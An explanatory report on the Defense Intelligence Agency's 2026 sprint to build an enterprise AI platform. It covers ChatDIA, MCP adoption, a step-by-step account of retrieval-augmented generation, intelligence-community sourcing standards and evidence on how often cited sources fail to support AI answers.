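# The Defense Intelligence Agency's 90-Day Sprint to Build an Enterprise AI Platform

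## What is the Defense Intelligence Agency, and what AI did it have before the sprint?

On 12 August 2026, Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney, chief AI officer of the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), said the agency was in a 90-day sprint to build an enterprise AI platform, meaning one set of AI services shared by the whole agency instead of separate tools for each office. DefenseScoop's *DIA’s artificial intelligence chief envisions ‘agent-to-agents’ interactions that support military operations* (2026) reports that Kinney also told the DoDIIS Worldwide conference in Tampa, Florida, that DIA was working on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools.

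DIA produces intelligence on foreign militaries for US commanders and policymakers. Its analysts work out how many missiles a country has, where its brigades are, and what a new radar can detect. Much of that work goes to the combatant commands, military headquarters such as Indo-Pacific Command that are each responsible for a region or function.

The agency belongs to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War), and its director reports to the defense secretary. It is also one of the intelligence agencies coordinated by the Director of National Intelligence, whose office has a say in how DIA's analysts work. At another conference in late August, Kinney cited two of that office's directives, on analytic standards and on sourcing. He took them to mean that an AI model should be able to explain how it reached its result, GovCIO Media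 & Research's *DOW CDAO* reports. An AI tool at DIA therefore has to meet both the Pentagon's rules for military computer systems and the intelligence community's rules for analysis.

### Language models, agents and a closed network

A large language model is an AI system that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary language. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text until it predicts well what comes next, then train it further to be useful in conversation. A model trained on public text won't contain last night's secret reporting, so someone has to supply it. The model can also write fluent, confident-sounding sentences that are false, and a false sentence in an intelligence report may reach a commander.

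An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools along the way. Asked about a missile brigade, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent might search several databases, find that two of them disagree, and leave a draft in a supervisor's queue. Usually, an agent runs a language model in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, such as a database search and a program for drafting reports. It picks a tool, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which picks the next step until the job is done or someone stops it. Some agents have much less freedom. In the office version that FedTech (2026) describes for federal agencies, a person lays out the steps and their order, states an objective such as delivering a report to a manager, and sets a schedule such as Monday through Friday.

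Many companies sell both, but DIA has difficulty using them because its most sensitive work happens on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the US government's top-secret network, which DIA also manages. (In 2023, the DIA Office of the Inspector General audited whether DIA's management of JWICS and its plan for modernizing it would keep the network resilient.) When someone types a question into a chatbot on the public web, the text travels to the company's computers, so a question containing top-secret material would leak it. A chatbot for JWICS therefore has to run on computers inside the classified environment. Someone has to bring the model in and security officials have to approve it, and much of this has to be repeated when the company releases a better model. Once inside, the model cannot look things up on the live internet.

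The people who do the work need security clearances too, and a typical AI startup has neither cleared staff nor a facility for classified work. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *NeedipeDIA Commercial Solutions Opening (CSO), Call # CSO-0025-001* (2025), which invited AI companies to submit proposals in April 2025, required both. Bidders had to have staff with clearances, or staff who could get them in time, and access to a facility fit for storing and processing classified material, possibly up to top secret.

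Approval is slow even for unclassified work. The Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to its list of tools for such work only at the end of August 2026, after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. That November, someone hacked an unclassified intelligence system of the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A single anonymous source familiar with the matter told DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*, that the disruption had not affected classified systems. Keeping classified and unclassified networks apart is meant to produce that result.

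### From scattered projects to a task force

DIA had an AI strategy by the end of 2023. Its chief technology officer at the time, Ramesh Menon, described a centralized governance model, a roadmap for each function and a "maturity framework" to standardize how defense agencies measure AI deployments (Bennet, 2023, *DIA to Operationalize AI in New Implementation Roadmap; Ramesh Menon Quoted*).

It is unclear what became of that, but it did not centralize much. Lt. Gen. Jeffrey Kruse, then DIA's director, picked Kinney as chief AI officer, and Kinney reviewed the agency's existing AI work. In a talk on 9 April 2026, he recalled that a number of projects were underway but that they were "bespoke" and "siloed". Offices had built tools for their own needs, and the tools did not connect or spread. By his account in Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*,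 he then told Kruse that DIA risked "driving ourselves into irrelevance in a short period of time."

This diagnosis comes from the man whose job was to fix the problem, and outsiders can check very little of it. DIA's inspector general independently examined whether the agency's AI efforts had improved collection and analysis, and whether technical or administrative barriers stood in the way. The final report, issued on 20 December 2024, made ten recommendations. The public summary, DIA Office of the Inspector General's *Artificial Intelligence Capabilities for Intelligence Collection and Analysis, Project 2023-1008* (2025), omits both the findings and the recommendations, though ten recommendations suggest that the auditors found things to fix.

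Scott Kirkpatrick, DIA's director for science and technology, gave an example that better supports Kinney's description, "siloed." DIA had one center for exploiting captured documents, photographs and video, and another for open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material. Kirkpatrick said both were "very IT heavy, very data driven," yet they were not making integrated investments in AI. DIA merged them, according to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026).

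DIA responded with Task Force Sabre, a team of 25 people with a 12-month mandate. The agency's April 2025 notice describes it as a temporary organization that would give DIA "foundational, enterprise-wide" AI capabilities and speed up their adoption. The notice also says warfighters need an advantage "in the era of Artificial General Intelligence and Agentic AI." That was an ambitious goal for 25 people in a year, and the task force's actual work was narrower. It put a chatbot on JWICS and revived a faster way of signing contracts that DIA had not used in years.

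Kinney was in a hurry because he thinks the United States has to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He is an Air Force major general and career intelligence officer who holds a second post as military and mobilization assistant to DIA's director, and his duties include speeding up digital modernization across the Pentagon's intelligence organizations. On *Modernizing the DIA with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a podcast from the US Army War College's journal War Room, he said his whole concern was the decision cycle, "because our peer competitors are working on capabilities to essentially outpace us." At the April talk he explained this using the OODA loop, the military term for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An enemy who gets through the loop faster forces you to react to a situation that has already changed, and he said Americans are not used to being in that position.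 According to Legal Tech Monitor's write-up of the talk (2026), he also compared the present with the 1930s, as a time when moving slowly against a strong power with grievances could be catastrophic. He urged his own staff to work as if a pursuer were right behind them and about to eat them.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on how fast Chinese and other rival services are, and the published remarks give no figures for that. It also assumes that the side that decides faster wins. A reader commenting under the War Room podcast objected that the United States had made decisions faster than much weaker enemies for some 25 years, including in Afghanistan, without getting the strategic result it wanted. Speed can still matter, since intelligence about a mobile missile launcher is useless once the launcher has moved, but its benefit can be judged only for a particular decision.

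### ChatDIA

The task force's best-known product is ChatDIA, DIA's classified chatbot on JWICS. DIA released it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and more widely in December. Breaking Defense calls it the first chatbot of its kind to run on that network. Neither that report nor the one in Legal Tech Monitor names the model it uses.

War Room describes ChatDIA as one of the quick wins DIA used to try to overcome cultural resistance, alongside mandatory basic AI training for the workforce. Kinney said at the conference covered in AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026) that by late August 2026 the training had three tiers, from beginner to top. DIA also puts AI systems through what Kirkpatrick calls a "quality assurance framework," meant to ensure that they are explainable and meet the agency's tradecraft standards. He told Federal News Network's webinar audience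 that this helps people "get through the hesitancy." It might, but some of the hesitancy is presumably well founded, since analysts put their names to judgments that others act on, and the framework should also confirm doubts that are justified.

The only available figure for how much ChatDIA has helped is that it was "already saving analysts hundreds of hours" in pulling data together. It comes from a technology commentator's enthusiastic summary of Kinney's April talk in Legal Tech Monitor, which does not present it as a direct quotation, so it is best read as the agency's own claim, reported secondhand. The summary gives no number of users, time period or method, and DIA does not appear to have published any of these. Without them, it is unclear how much time the tool saves each analyst. A saving of 900 hours would be less than an hour each for a thousand users, but more than two working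 weeks each for ten. A proper measurement would time the same tasks with and without the tool, and would subtract the time analysts spend checking its output.

DIA had other AI besides ChatDIA before the sprint. In his talk, Kinney also described using AI to automate part of foreign disclosure review, the laborious process of removing what allies may not see from a document before sharing it with, say, NATO. *DIA Expands AI, OSINT Efforts for Cyber Intelligence Missions* (Edwards, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Eric Miller, the agency's senior adviser for open-source intelligence, described using AI to sift "tens of thousands of pieces of data or tens of millions," with automation to get the resulting reports out faster. In late August, Kinney said of both DIA and the federal government as a whole, "We're in the very early stages," according to GovCIO Media & Research.

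### The Digital Modernization Accelerator

The task force had a 12-month mandate, but on 1 March 2026 DIA made it permanent as the Digital Modernization Accelerator, nicknamed the "Maverick Accelerator." It has a hub-and-spoke design. The hub contains central governance, funding decisions and the agency's few technical specialists. The spokes are teams inside DIA's directorates and the combatant commands that work close to users and come up with uses for AI. When something works in one spoke, the hub is supposed to test and validate it in a standard way, then offer it to everyone.

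The hub-and-spoke design makes sense as a response to the complaint about bespoke projects. Offices still develop tools for their own problems, but they no longer each have to do their own testing. The design also suits an agency short of staff. Kirkpatrick describes DIA going through workforce reductions and an efficiency review at about this time. The obvious risk is delays at the hub. If a spoke has to wait half a year for a few overworked specialists to validate its tool, it will go back to using the tool quietly on its own, and the silos will return. No public evidence yet shows whether that is happening.

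The accelerator also sends "mission integration teams" of three or four data scientists and engineers to combatant commands, where they help staff use the new tools and reorganize their work to take advantage of them. The reorganization probably brings most of the gain. A chatbot that drafts a summary in a minute saves little time if the summary then waits two days for four signatures. The first team went to Indo-Pacific Command in January 2026, while the task force still existed. Kinney called the pilot "a huge success," but he was assessing his own program, and the reports of his talk do not say what the team changed. By April, DIA had also sent a team to Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, and was assembling more.

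In an April talk covered by Breaking Defense, Kinney said the next step was to take DIA's new applications, "tie them together and build agents," and that the agency was moving very rapidly toward agents on its classified systems. An agent can use only the data and tools that someone has connected to it. Different offices had built the applications separately, on databases older than any of the applications, so connecting them required shared infrastructure. In August, Kinney gave DIA 90 days to build it.

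## What exactly did DIA announce, and what has been reported since?

Kinney announced the sprint at DoDIIS Worldwide, a conference hosted by DIA and named after the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System. NITAAC (2026), a federal purchasing office, lists the conference for 9 to 12 August at the Tampa Convention Center. SAP NS2's *DoDIIS Worldwide Conference*, a software company's event listing, reprints DIA's invitation, which mentions industry partners along with military leaders, academics and allies. Some of Kinney's listeners had presumably come to sell software to agencies like DIA.

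Kinney spoke on the last day, on a panel with the chief AI officers of the FBI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. According to DefenseScoop, he said DIA was already in the sprint, which would produce an "AI enterprise platform service." He said DIA was also working on another "deliverable," MCP, which would provide "a more universal way" to access intelligence data. He presented both as groundwork for agents, which he thought DIA might build within about a year, though he was careful not to promise it.

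Federal News Network covered the panel the next day. Edwards (2026), in *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, summarized that report on 17 August and included details missing from DefenseScoop's account. The platform would be DIA's first for the whole enterprise. DIA was also updating ChatDIA to work with MCP and agents. It planned to pair agents with older databases first and turn to particular missions later.

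Kinney described the platform more fully about two weeks later, on a panel with Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, at the Intelligence and National Security Summit in Bethesda, Maryland. The panel probably took place on 27 August, the date in a GovCIO Media & Research photo caption. The article's text gives 29 August, but INSA (2026), one of the summit's two organizers, lists the summit's dates as 26 and 27 August.

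Everything public about the sprint seems to come from Kinney's remarks at these two events. DIA does not appear to have released a plan or a press release. The articles largely agree, but that adds little evidence because they are repeating the same man. He is the official in charge, and there is no particular reason to doubt that the sprint was real, but his account of what it would produce describes only what was intended.

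### What the platform would contain

After the Bethesda panel, GovCIO Media & Research named four deliverables:

- A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) capability would find relevant documents in DIA's own holdings and give them to a language model to answer from.
- The ChatDIA Gateway would be the internal entry point through which DIA deploys and manages AI tools.
- An MCP connection would let AI applications use some of DIA's legacy datasets, meaning older databases that nobody designed with current AI tools in mind.
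- A collection management capability would presumably help staff decide what intelligence to gather next, and by what means.

The article introduces these with "such as," so there may be others.

In collection management, a manager turns a question into a request that a collector can act on. If a planner at Indo-Pacific Command wants to know whether a missile brigade has left its garrison, the request might be for a picture of six particular garages before Thursday. The manager checks whether anyone already has the answer. If nobody does, the manager must choose among satellites, aircraft, intercepted communications and human sources, which other people also want for their own questions. Once the picture arrives, someone checks whether it answered the question or whether to ask again.

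It is unclear from the reports which part of this job DIA's tool would do. It might only search old requests for duplicates, which would be useful and fairly safe. It might also recommend which satellite to point where, in which case a bad recommendation could mean nobody was watching the garages on the day the brigade left. In Tampa, Kinney had imagined a future "collection management agent" that would communicate with agents in other parts of a command. DIA's tool could be a first step toward that, but this is a guess.

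It is also somewhat unclear what the gateway is. AFCEA's report from Bethesda calls it ChatDIA, which is also the chatbot's name. In commercial software, an AI gateway is usually a layer between users and several AI models that checks what each user may do, passes the request to a suitable model and keeps a log. DIA may be putting such a layer behind the chatbot its analysts already use, which would fit with Edwards's report that DIA was updating ChatDIA. If so, the 90 days look more realistic, because DIA would be extending a working product on a network where it already has approval to run one.

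Kinney told the Bethesda audience that the platform would let DIA query language models, RAG tools and legacy datasets, then aggregate the results. Today an analyst with a question about a radar might have to ask the chatbot, search a document store, look in an old equipment database and combine the answers by hand. With the platform, the analyst would ask once and get a combined answer. The quality of that answer would depend heavily on what happens when the sources disagree.

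He also wanted the platform to make it easier to bring in new tools. AFCEA quotes him as saying that DIA was aiming for "open architectures" with "plug and play" parts, more than for buying and deploying things. This follows from his complaint in April about bespoke projects. If every office connects its own chatbot to its own database, each office has to redo that work when the model is replaced, whereas with one platform DIA could in principle replace the model once.

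Agents are not among the four named deliverables. Kinney said in Bethesda that DIA still had to build up its ability to test, verify and continuously monitor agents.

### Has DIA adopted the Model Context Protocol?

GovCIO Media & Research's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve* also covered the Tampa panel, making five accounts of DIA's work with MCP. They differ in how far along they make the work sound.

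| Kinney's remarks | Account | Wording on MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Tampa, 12 August | DefenseScoop | a "deliverable" that is "in the works" |
| Tampa, 12 August | GovCIO Media & Research | "developing Mission Model Context Protocol capabilities" |
| Tampa, 12 August | Edwards, from Federal News Network | "adopting" in the article, "adopted" in the page's description for search engines |
| Bethesda, late August | GovCIO Media & Research | a planned connection to "some of its legacy datasets" |
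| Bethesda, late August | AFCEA | work on "certain legacy datasets" |

Only the search description describes the adoption in the past tense, and the article itself does not support that. Someone probably shortened "is adopting" to fit. AFCEA's wording deserves the most weight because it quotes Kinney directly. He said his team was working "to MCP" certain datasets.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an existing public standard, although DefenseScoop's phrase "a model context protocol" could suggest that DIA was writing its own. DIA has to build an MCP server for each dataset, a program that provides the data to AI applications in the form the standard prescribes. The phrase "Mission Model Context Protocol" appears only in GovCIO's report from Tampa. It might be DIA's name for its own set of servers, or a reporter might have misheard.

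It is less clear whether the MCP work was part of the sprint. DefenseScoop describes it as "another" deliverable, and Kinney said in Bethesda that his team was "also" working on it, but GovCIO's Bethesda report places it inside the platform. This affects how to judge the result, because if MCP was a separate project, DIA could have finished the sprint on time without connecting any old databases.

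So DIA had decided to use MCP and, by late August 2026, was working to connect some of its older datasets through it. Nobody has publicly reported that a connection was finished or that an analyst had used one. "Adopted" is fair if it means that DIA chose the standard, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that DIA's data was already available through MCP.

### When the 90 days ran out

DIA did not publish a start date for the sprint, but it was under way on 12 August and, according to the reports from Bethesda, still under way about 27 August. A 90-day period that covers both dates must have begun between 29 May and 12 August. If the sprint was on schedule, it ended between 27 August and 10 November. It could have run into December on schedule only if DIA was counting working days, which none of the reports suggests.

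The possible start dates overlap with a push from the White House. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) reports that President Trump issued a national security memorandum in June 2026 directing intelligence agencies to buy AI faster and work more with commercial companies. Kinney doesn't link the sprint to the memorandum in any of the reports, and he was already talking about connecting DIA's applications in April, though the sprint would make sense as a response.

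As of 5 December 2026, neither DIA nor the trade press appears to have reported whether the agency finished the platform, missed the deadline or let in its first users. The latest coverage of the sprint itself seems to be from the Bethesda summit. In mid-September Collins listed DIA among agencies that "plan to employ and scale" AI in the near future, but that would have been true whether the sprint was going well or badly.

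The silence is weak evidence against a clean finish on time, since an official who mentions a deadline to a hall full of vendors would probably like to tell them he had met it. But DIA has no obvious duty to report on an internal system. By Executive Gov's dates, Kinney's talk describing the last one, ChatDIA, came about four months after its wider release. A similar gap after a November finish would put the news in about March 2027.

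### What DIA has not disclosed

The published accounts leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the project, including its cost, vendors, AI models, number of intended users and test for success. They also do not identify the legacy datasets or the network on which the platform would run. The network is probably JWICS, since ChatDIA runs there, but the platform could extend to other networks.

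DIA has reasons to keep some of this quiet. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of the connected databases to decide where to look, and the name of the model to decide which weaknesses to study. A rough budget or a count of users would probably be less useful to an adversary. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reports that Katie Noyes, the FBI's chief AI officer, said at the same conference that the bureau had 139 approved uses of AI and found the price "a little steep." The FBI had listed only 50 uses in its public inventory in January. The comparison is not quite fair to DIA, because most of the FBI's AI has gone to law enforcement, which is easier to discuss in public, but the FBI's count can at least be checked against next year's.

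It is unclear who the platform's vendors are, although Kinney did talk about buying. Edwards reports that DIA had completed eight or nine "other transaction" agreements, which let agencies buy prototypes outside most federal contracting rules, but the reports do not tie any of them to the platform. Kinney's statements would be consistent with DIA assembling the platform mostly from software it already owns or paying one company to supply nearly all of it.

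The most important omission is a test for success. In software development, a sprint is a fixed period, usually a few weeks, in which a team builds as much as it can. If the work runs late, the team normally keeps the deadline and cuts the scope, so a 90-day sprint can end on time with very little built. DIA could truthfully announce that it had stood up an enterprise AI platform whether 20 testers could log in to a gateway connected to one database or several thousand analysts were using all four deliverables every day.

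A usable test would name the users, the data and the result. For example, DIA could have said that by 10 November, 500 analysts would be able to search three named databases with a single question and get a sourced answer faster than they could by hand, with no more mistakes. DIA has not made any such target public.

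## How would the platform answer an analyst's question, and could the answer be checked?

Suppose an analyst at Indo-Pacific Command asks ChatDIA whether a certain missile brigade has left its garrison since Monday. According to Kinney, the platform would query language models, a RAG capability and legacy datasets, then combine the results. He has not publicly described the steps in between, but ordinary software industry practice suggests most of them, and DIA's April 2025 call for prototypes adds a few details. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (2025) lists what DIA requested, though DIA may have built something different.

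| Step | What is public about DIA |
|---|---|
| Login and permissions | DIA asked bidders for user authentication and detailed control over who may see which data |
| Routing by the gateway | Kinney named a gateway; how it would choose a model is unconfirmed |
| Splitting documents into passages | General practice only |
| Turning text into vectors | DIA asked for vector databases |
| Ranking the passages | General practice only |
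| Composing one answer | Kinney said the platform would aggregate results; the method is unconfirmed |
| Citing sources | Kinney said DIA must be able to explain where information came from; the format is unconfirmed |

### Logging in and choosing a model

The system first has to identify the analyst, usually from her personal digital certificate. It then looks up what she may read. A top-secret clearance doesn't entitle her to everything on a top-secret network, because agencies restrict some reports to small groups. In its 2025 call, DIA asked for "fine-grained data entitlements management," which means setting permissions on small pieces of data instead of on a whole database.

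Kinney also said his team still had to work on a "zero-trust side" with DIA's chief information officer, DefenseScoop reports, although he was talking about agents. Under zero trust, a system checks each request instead of trusting anyone already on the network. For the brigade question, the document store and the equipment database would each check the analyst's permissions, even if the gateway had already done so.

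The gateway then routes the question. A commercial gateway might use a small, cheap model for a request to shorten an email, and a larger model with a document search for a question about a brigade. Some gateways sort requests by fixed rules, and others use a language model. If the gateway misclassifies the brigade question as needing no documents, the model has only its training data, which ends long before Monday, and may make something up.

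DIA may have left some of this choice to its users. The 2025 call asked for an interface where users could choose among several language models, and for capacity to serve more than 2,000 users at once. It also asked for a cache, which stores earlier outputs so that the system doesn't have to repeat the same work. The cache would also need permission checks. Without them, it could give an answer based on a restricted report to someone who asks the same question but doesn't have permission to see that report.

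### Finding the right passages

Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into short passages, because a language model can take in only so much text at once and a 40-page report may contain only two relevant sentences. *AI Collaboration & Partnership*, a 2025 issue of the National Security Agency's technical journal *The Next Wave*, includes a study of RAG for intelligence analysis that used a public test collection. The collection's organizers had cut about 11 million web pages into roughly 113 million passages of ten sentences, each sharing five sentences with the next.

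The overlap keeps a sentence together with the one that explains it. For example, a report might say, "The brigade's launchers were in their garages on Monday. They were gone by Wednesday." Without the overlap, if the software cut between those two sentences, the second passage wouldn't mention the brigade, and a search for the brigade might miss it.

Classified documents are harder to split because their paragraphs can have different classifications. A passage that spans a secret paragraph and a top-secret one must be marked top secret, unless the software cuts at the boundary and loses the overlap. Each passage must also keep its report number, date and access restrictions for the later steps to work.

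An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, meaning a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the analyst asks her question, the software turns that into a vector too and looks for the passages closest to it. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For a question q and a passage p, the software multiplies the matching numbers, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors:

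cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score of 0 means they are at right angles and, by this measure, unrelated.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom has a meaning that anyone can name. This invented example uses only two. The first measures how much a text is about the brigade's garrison, and the second measures how much it is about launchers on the move. The analyst's question becomes (0.8, 0.6), whose length is the square root of 0.64 + 0.36, or 1. The three passages below also have length 1, so the division changes nothing.

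| Passage | Vector | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human source reports that launchers drove out of the garrison on Tuesday night | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| A satellite report counts six launchers at the garrison on Monday | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 | 0.80 |
| A report describes another brigade's road march | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

The human source's report scores highest and contains the answer. But suppose the agency restricts that report to a small group to protect the source, and the analyst isn't in the group. The permission filter removes the passage, so the platform uses the satellite report instead. She reads that six launchers were at the garrison on Monday, with a correct citation. The launchers have since left, but her screen might not show that a report was withheld.

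The filter worked as intended here, and intelligence agencies had this problem long before AI, since no analyst sees everything. However, a colleague who knew about the restricted report might have told her to talk to someone before publishing. The platform could show a notice that it had withheld something, but sometimes even that would reveal too much. It could at least write "no later report among those available to you" instead of the false statement "the brigade has not moved."

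The filter also has to run before the software ranks the passages. If the software picks the single best passage first and that passage is restricted, the analyst gets nothing, even if she is allowed to see the second-best one. If the software checks permissions only after the model has written the answer, the model has already processed the restricted report and may have included some of it.

Cosine similarity measures roughly what a text is about, not whether it is true. It is also often bad at negation, so "the brigade has left" and "the brigade has not left" tend to get similar vectors. Vector search can also miss exact names, such as the designation of one radar among several related ones. Many systems therefore add keyword search and use another model to re-rank the combined results. NAVWAR, the US Navy's information warfare systems command, required this combination in a call for its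 own RAG system, along with verifiable citations for every response. DIA hasn't said which kind of search it uses.

The study in The Next Wave compared vector search with traditional keyword search on 120 questions. Researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write a summary from each search's results and then judge which summary was better. It chose the vector-search summary 56 times and the keyword-search summary 22 times, with 42 ties. AI judges tend to favor whichever summary they read first, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and counted a win only when the same summary won both times. The questions came from web searches (one was about the cost of funerals in Australia), so the result may not apply to questions that depend on a unit number.

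The same research teams built a prototype that lets an analyst ask questions about a large set of documents. It did well when one document contained the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver. It had trouble when the answer was scattered across documents, such as a list of every product they mention. It could also fail to connect person A to person C through person B if the relevant documents reached the model in separate batches. The question about one brigade is the easier kind. If the analyst asked which of a country's brigades had moved this year, she might get a list that looks complete but omits some of them.

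### Writing one answer from several sources

The software now gives the language model the question, the surviving passages and instructions, typically to answer only from those passages and to cite them. Kinney's design also brings in legacy datasets, which mostly contain rows and columns instead of prose. A program therefore has to turn the question into a database query, a step that uses the MCP connection. For example, an old equipment database might list the brigade with eight launchers in an entry last updated two years ago.

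A careful answer from the platform would say that a satellite report showed six launchers on Monday, that an older database lists eight, and that no available report covers the days since. If the platform instead said that two of the brigade's eight launchers had left, it could footnote both sources. The footnotes would lead to real documents with the right figures, and the subtraction would be correct, but neither document supports the claim that two launchers left. They might have been under a roof on Monday, or the brigade might have given them up a year ago.

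Asking several models would not help much with this mistake. If three models are given the same two figures and all answer that two launchers have left, their agreement adds little evidence, because they used the same figures and were probably trained on much of the same text. Disagreement would be more useful, because it would give the analyst a reason to open the documents.

To cite sources, a model usually receives each passage with an identifier and writes that identifier after any sentence that relies on the passage. Ordinary software then turns the identifier into a link, and can easily check that it belongs to a real passage and that the analyst is allowed to open it. These checks catch invented reports, which chatbots are known to produce when they write references from memory, but they don't establish that the passage supports the sentence.

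### What Directives 203 and 206 require

The two directives that Kinney cited come from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets standards for analysis, which ODNI first issued in 2007 and revised in January 2015 and June 2023, according to its public page on them. The 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine tradecraft standards, several of which would affect how an analyst could use the brigade answer.

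An analytic product has to describe how good its sources are. It also has to distinguish what the sources reported from what the analyst assumed or concluded. The careless answer about two missing launchers fails this requirement because it presents a conclusion as a reported fact. Analysts also have to consider plausible alternatives, such as the launchers being under a roof.

ODNI prescribes words for probability. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. A product must not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence. A language model may write "probably" only because the word fits the sentence, and a commander used to the official scale could take it to mean a probability that nobody estimated. Software can check that a draft uses the approved words, but the analyst has to judge whether 55 to 80 percent is the right range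 for this brigade.

The 2015 text of ODNI's Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for a numbered endnote each time a product cites a source directly or a specific part of the analysis depends on one. The endnote has to identify who produced the source, when, and how to find it, and give the page number where there is one. Analysts also have to describe anything that bears on a source's quality, such as its age, its access to the information, its possible bias, or the chance that an adversary planted it. ODNI strongly encourages a summary of all the sources, including which ones conflict.

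An endnote should point to the most original source that presents the information in usable form. If ChatDIA summarizes a satellite report, the analyst should normally open that report and cite it. Sometimes the AI output is itself the source. According to Federal News Network, ODNI issued a supplementary standard in December 2024 on citing public and commercial information, which tells intelligence officers how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems.

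Directive 206 applies to designated types of finished analysis that an agency sends to outside readers. It doesn't cover answers on an analyst's screen, so poor citations in ChatDIA's answers would not violate it. But the analyst would then have to do the sourcing herself before publishing, which could take up much of the time the tool had saved her.

Neither directive mentions AI, but a third, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), told agencies to design AI, "when relevant," so that their staff can meet Directives 203 and 206. Agencies were also to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable," and to tell recipients when AI had produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, with some exceptions for security. Staff remained responsible for any analysis they based on AI. The directive built on an October 2024 memorandum from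 President Biden, so later policy may have changed parts of it.

How to test whether a model meets these standards is less settled. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* is a research question from an Air Force unit about how to verify that a language model complies with Directive 203. Scoring human work against the directive is already hard. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) questioned whether the scale ODNI uses for this is reliable or valid. If two trained reviewers can disagree about the same report, a claim that a model complies with Directive 203 needs to include who did the scoring and how often a second reviewer agreed.

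### Kinney's standard

At the summit in Bethesda, Kinney called it "absolutely unimpeachable" that DIA must be able to show where an answer's information came from and how the model arrived at the answer. He called the difficulty of doing this the "black box problem." He said DIA takes it very seriously and that it had "held us back" with certain capabilities the agency had seen, GovCIO Media & Research reports. Ramesh Menon, then DIA's technology chief, had said in 2023 that he wanted explainable AI, according to The Washington Times' *US military intelligence officials eye AI strategy*.

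Kinney did not name the capabilities that DIA had held back, so it is unclear how they differed from ChatDIA. ChatDIA presumably runs on a large language model and therefore has the black box problem too, so DIA evidently accepts less than a full explanation of how a model works.

He makes two demands. The first is to explain where the information came from, which means showing sources. RAG helps a great deal with that because the system has a short list of the passages it gave the model, whereas a model that answers from its training alone usually can't identify which of the billions of pages it trained on produced a claim. The second is to explain how the model got from those passages to its answer. RAG doesn't provide that explanation, because it changes the text the model is given but leaves the model's internal workings as opaque as before.

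### Do the cited sources support the answers?

Cited sources have often failed to support the answers that cite them, at least with models from 2024 and early 2025. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. They broke the answers into individual statements and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, mostly by machine, with doctors reviewing a sample. For GPT-4o with web search, the setup closest to RAG, the cited sources failed to support about 30 percent of the statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

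Web search is a harsh test because the web is full of poor sources, whereas DIA would search its own holdings. Legal research tools may be a closer comparison, since they search curated collections for professionals who can get into serious trouble over a false citation. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani, Dahl and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial RAG products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. It counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The products hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. They did better than GPT-4 without legal documents, but much worse than some of the vendors' advertising had suggested.

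The researchers wrote many of those legal questions to be difficult, so the rate in everyday use may have been lower. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable than those older ones and probably cite better, but the problem may remain, and DIA has published no error rate.

It could measure one fairly easily by having experienced analysts mark every statement in 200 real answers as supported, partly supported or unsupported by its citation. A second group could mark a portion again to see how often the two groups agree. The reviewers should also search for relevant reports that the answer left out. In the brigade example, every citation was accurate and the answer was still wrong, so checking citations alone would not have caught the error.

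Software can do some of the checking as the analyst reads. The Next Wave describes a prototype that extracts claims from an AI summary and its source documents, turns them into vectors and compares them by cosine similarity. It shows direct matches in green, claims with similar meanings in purple, and claims it cannot trace to a source in yellow, so an analyst in a hurry could check the yellow ones first. The article gives no error rate for the tool, and similarity has the same weakness here as in the search. For example, the claim that two launchers left and the report of six launchers at the garrison are about the same things, so the software might mark the claim purple even though the report doesn't support it.

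### Can the model explain its reasoning?

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. To produce each word, the computer does a long series of multiplications and additions with these numbers. Engineers with access to the model can inspect every number and still be unable to explain why it wrote "left" instead of "remained." Researchers are making some progress, and the study in The Next Wave includes early work on finding internal patterns that accompany mistakes, but that work was still at the research stage when it was published.

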